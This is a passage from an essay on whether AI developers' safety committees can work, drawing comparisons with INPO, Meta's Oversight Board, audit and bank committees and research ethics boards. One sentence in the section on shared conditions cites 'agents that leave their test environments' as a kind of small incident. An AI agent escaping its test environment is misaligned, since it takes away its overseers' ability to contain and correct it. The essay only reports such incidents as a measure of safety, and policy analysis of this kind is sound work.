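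INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most American utilities were local monopolies, so a company that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a neighboring utility, and it lost little by explaining a safety problem to other utilities. An AI developer that delays a model may lose sales to the same companies whose staff would inspect it under a similar system.

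### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post. The board began taking cases in 2020. It can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta must obey unless that would break the law. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to answer these recommendations publicly, normally within 60 days, but may refuse them.

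Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, into which it put $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back, so it cannot punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the board's current budget. But the board's members know that they depend on Meta for future funding.

Meta has generally obeyed the Oversight Board's binding decisions. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had also fully or partly carried out about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable figure for advice the company was free to ignore, but it counts every recommendation equally. If 75 of 100 recommendations asked for clearer wording and the other 25 would cost the company money, the company could refuse all 25 and still score 75%.

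Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but it cannot stop Meta from changing the rules that apply to billions of them. Meta bypassed the board when it made its largest recent policy change in January 2025, announcing that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure.

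OpenAI has a similar division of power. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, while management writes the thresholds that determine which dangers staff look for. The committee's veto matters far more than a decision about a single post, because one release can affect hundreds of millions of people. Meta's compliance is a poor guide to whether OpenAI would obey an expensive order, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing.

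### Which conditions do AI developers share?

The more successful bodies had help from outside the committee room. The table compares four kinds of help.

| Body | Measurable failures | Regulator behind it | Professional standards | Shared losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committees | Yes, though often years late | Strong | Detailed accounting rules, licensed auditors | Few |
| Bank risk committees | Yes | Strong | Partial | Some, through deposit insurance and panics |
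| Research ethics boards | Rarely | Legal approval rule, few inspections | Medical ethics and federal rules | Few |
| INPO | Yes, including small ones | Strong | Detailed operating standards | Yes, partly by law |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Disputed | Weak in the United States | Loose | None |
| AI safety committees, 2026 | Small incidents only | Partial | Early | Almost none |

A nuclear plant produces many small failures before it has a large one, so inspectors can see whether it is improving. AI developers now have some equivalents, such as agents that leave their test environments. But each new model has different abilities and faces different tests, so a fall in incidents could mean that the models are safer or that people are looking less carefully. The absence of a disaster is even less informative. If every release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have an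 82% chance of making 20 releases without one.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, advice from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, began to work after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had closed the plant. The European Commission has somewhat similar power over AI developers because it can restrict the sale of a model. No American agency has to approve a model before release, and California's law punishes a developer mainly for breaking promises it wrote itself. An AI safety committee in the United States therefore has no regulator behind it unless officials improvise that backing, as they did with GPT-5.6.

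An auditor who objects to a company's accounts can cite a published rule, and can lose their licence for ignoring it. A member of an AI safety committee usually has only the company's own thresholds and personal judgment to rely on. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could help once it exists, if it writes rules precise enough for a director to say that management has broken one.

**Shared losses.** A scandal at one AI developer may bring stricter laws for all of them, so each has some stake in the others' safety. In the short run, though, a rival may gain the customers that an unsafe company loses. Congress could change this with a version of the Price-Anderson Act. The developer in the earlier example expects to gain $10 billion from an early release and to lose $5 billion. Suppose four rivals would each have to pay $50 billion if the model caused a disaster. A 1% chance of disaster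 would give each rival an expected cost of $500 million, or $2 billion in total. They would have good reason to pay for inspectors and to demand that the developer let them in. But $2 billion is less than the $5 billion the developer still expects to make, so the rivals could not profitably pay it to wait, and someone would also need the power to stop the release.

These comparisons differ in the quality of their evidence and in how closely they resemble AI. The studies of audit and bank committees have the best data, and those committees have the same legal form as a board's safety committee. But the studies mostly measure harm to a company's own investors, whom directors already have a duty to protect. If requiring a committee made little difference even there, it would be optimistic to expect more when most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Ethics boards and INPO are closer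 to AI in this respect, since patients and people living near a reactor bear much of the danger, but the evidence about them comes from three test cases, incomplete inspections and the history of one industry. Meta's board resembles an AI committee mainly because it depends on a technology company, and its cases involve much smaller sums.
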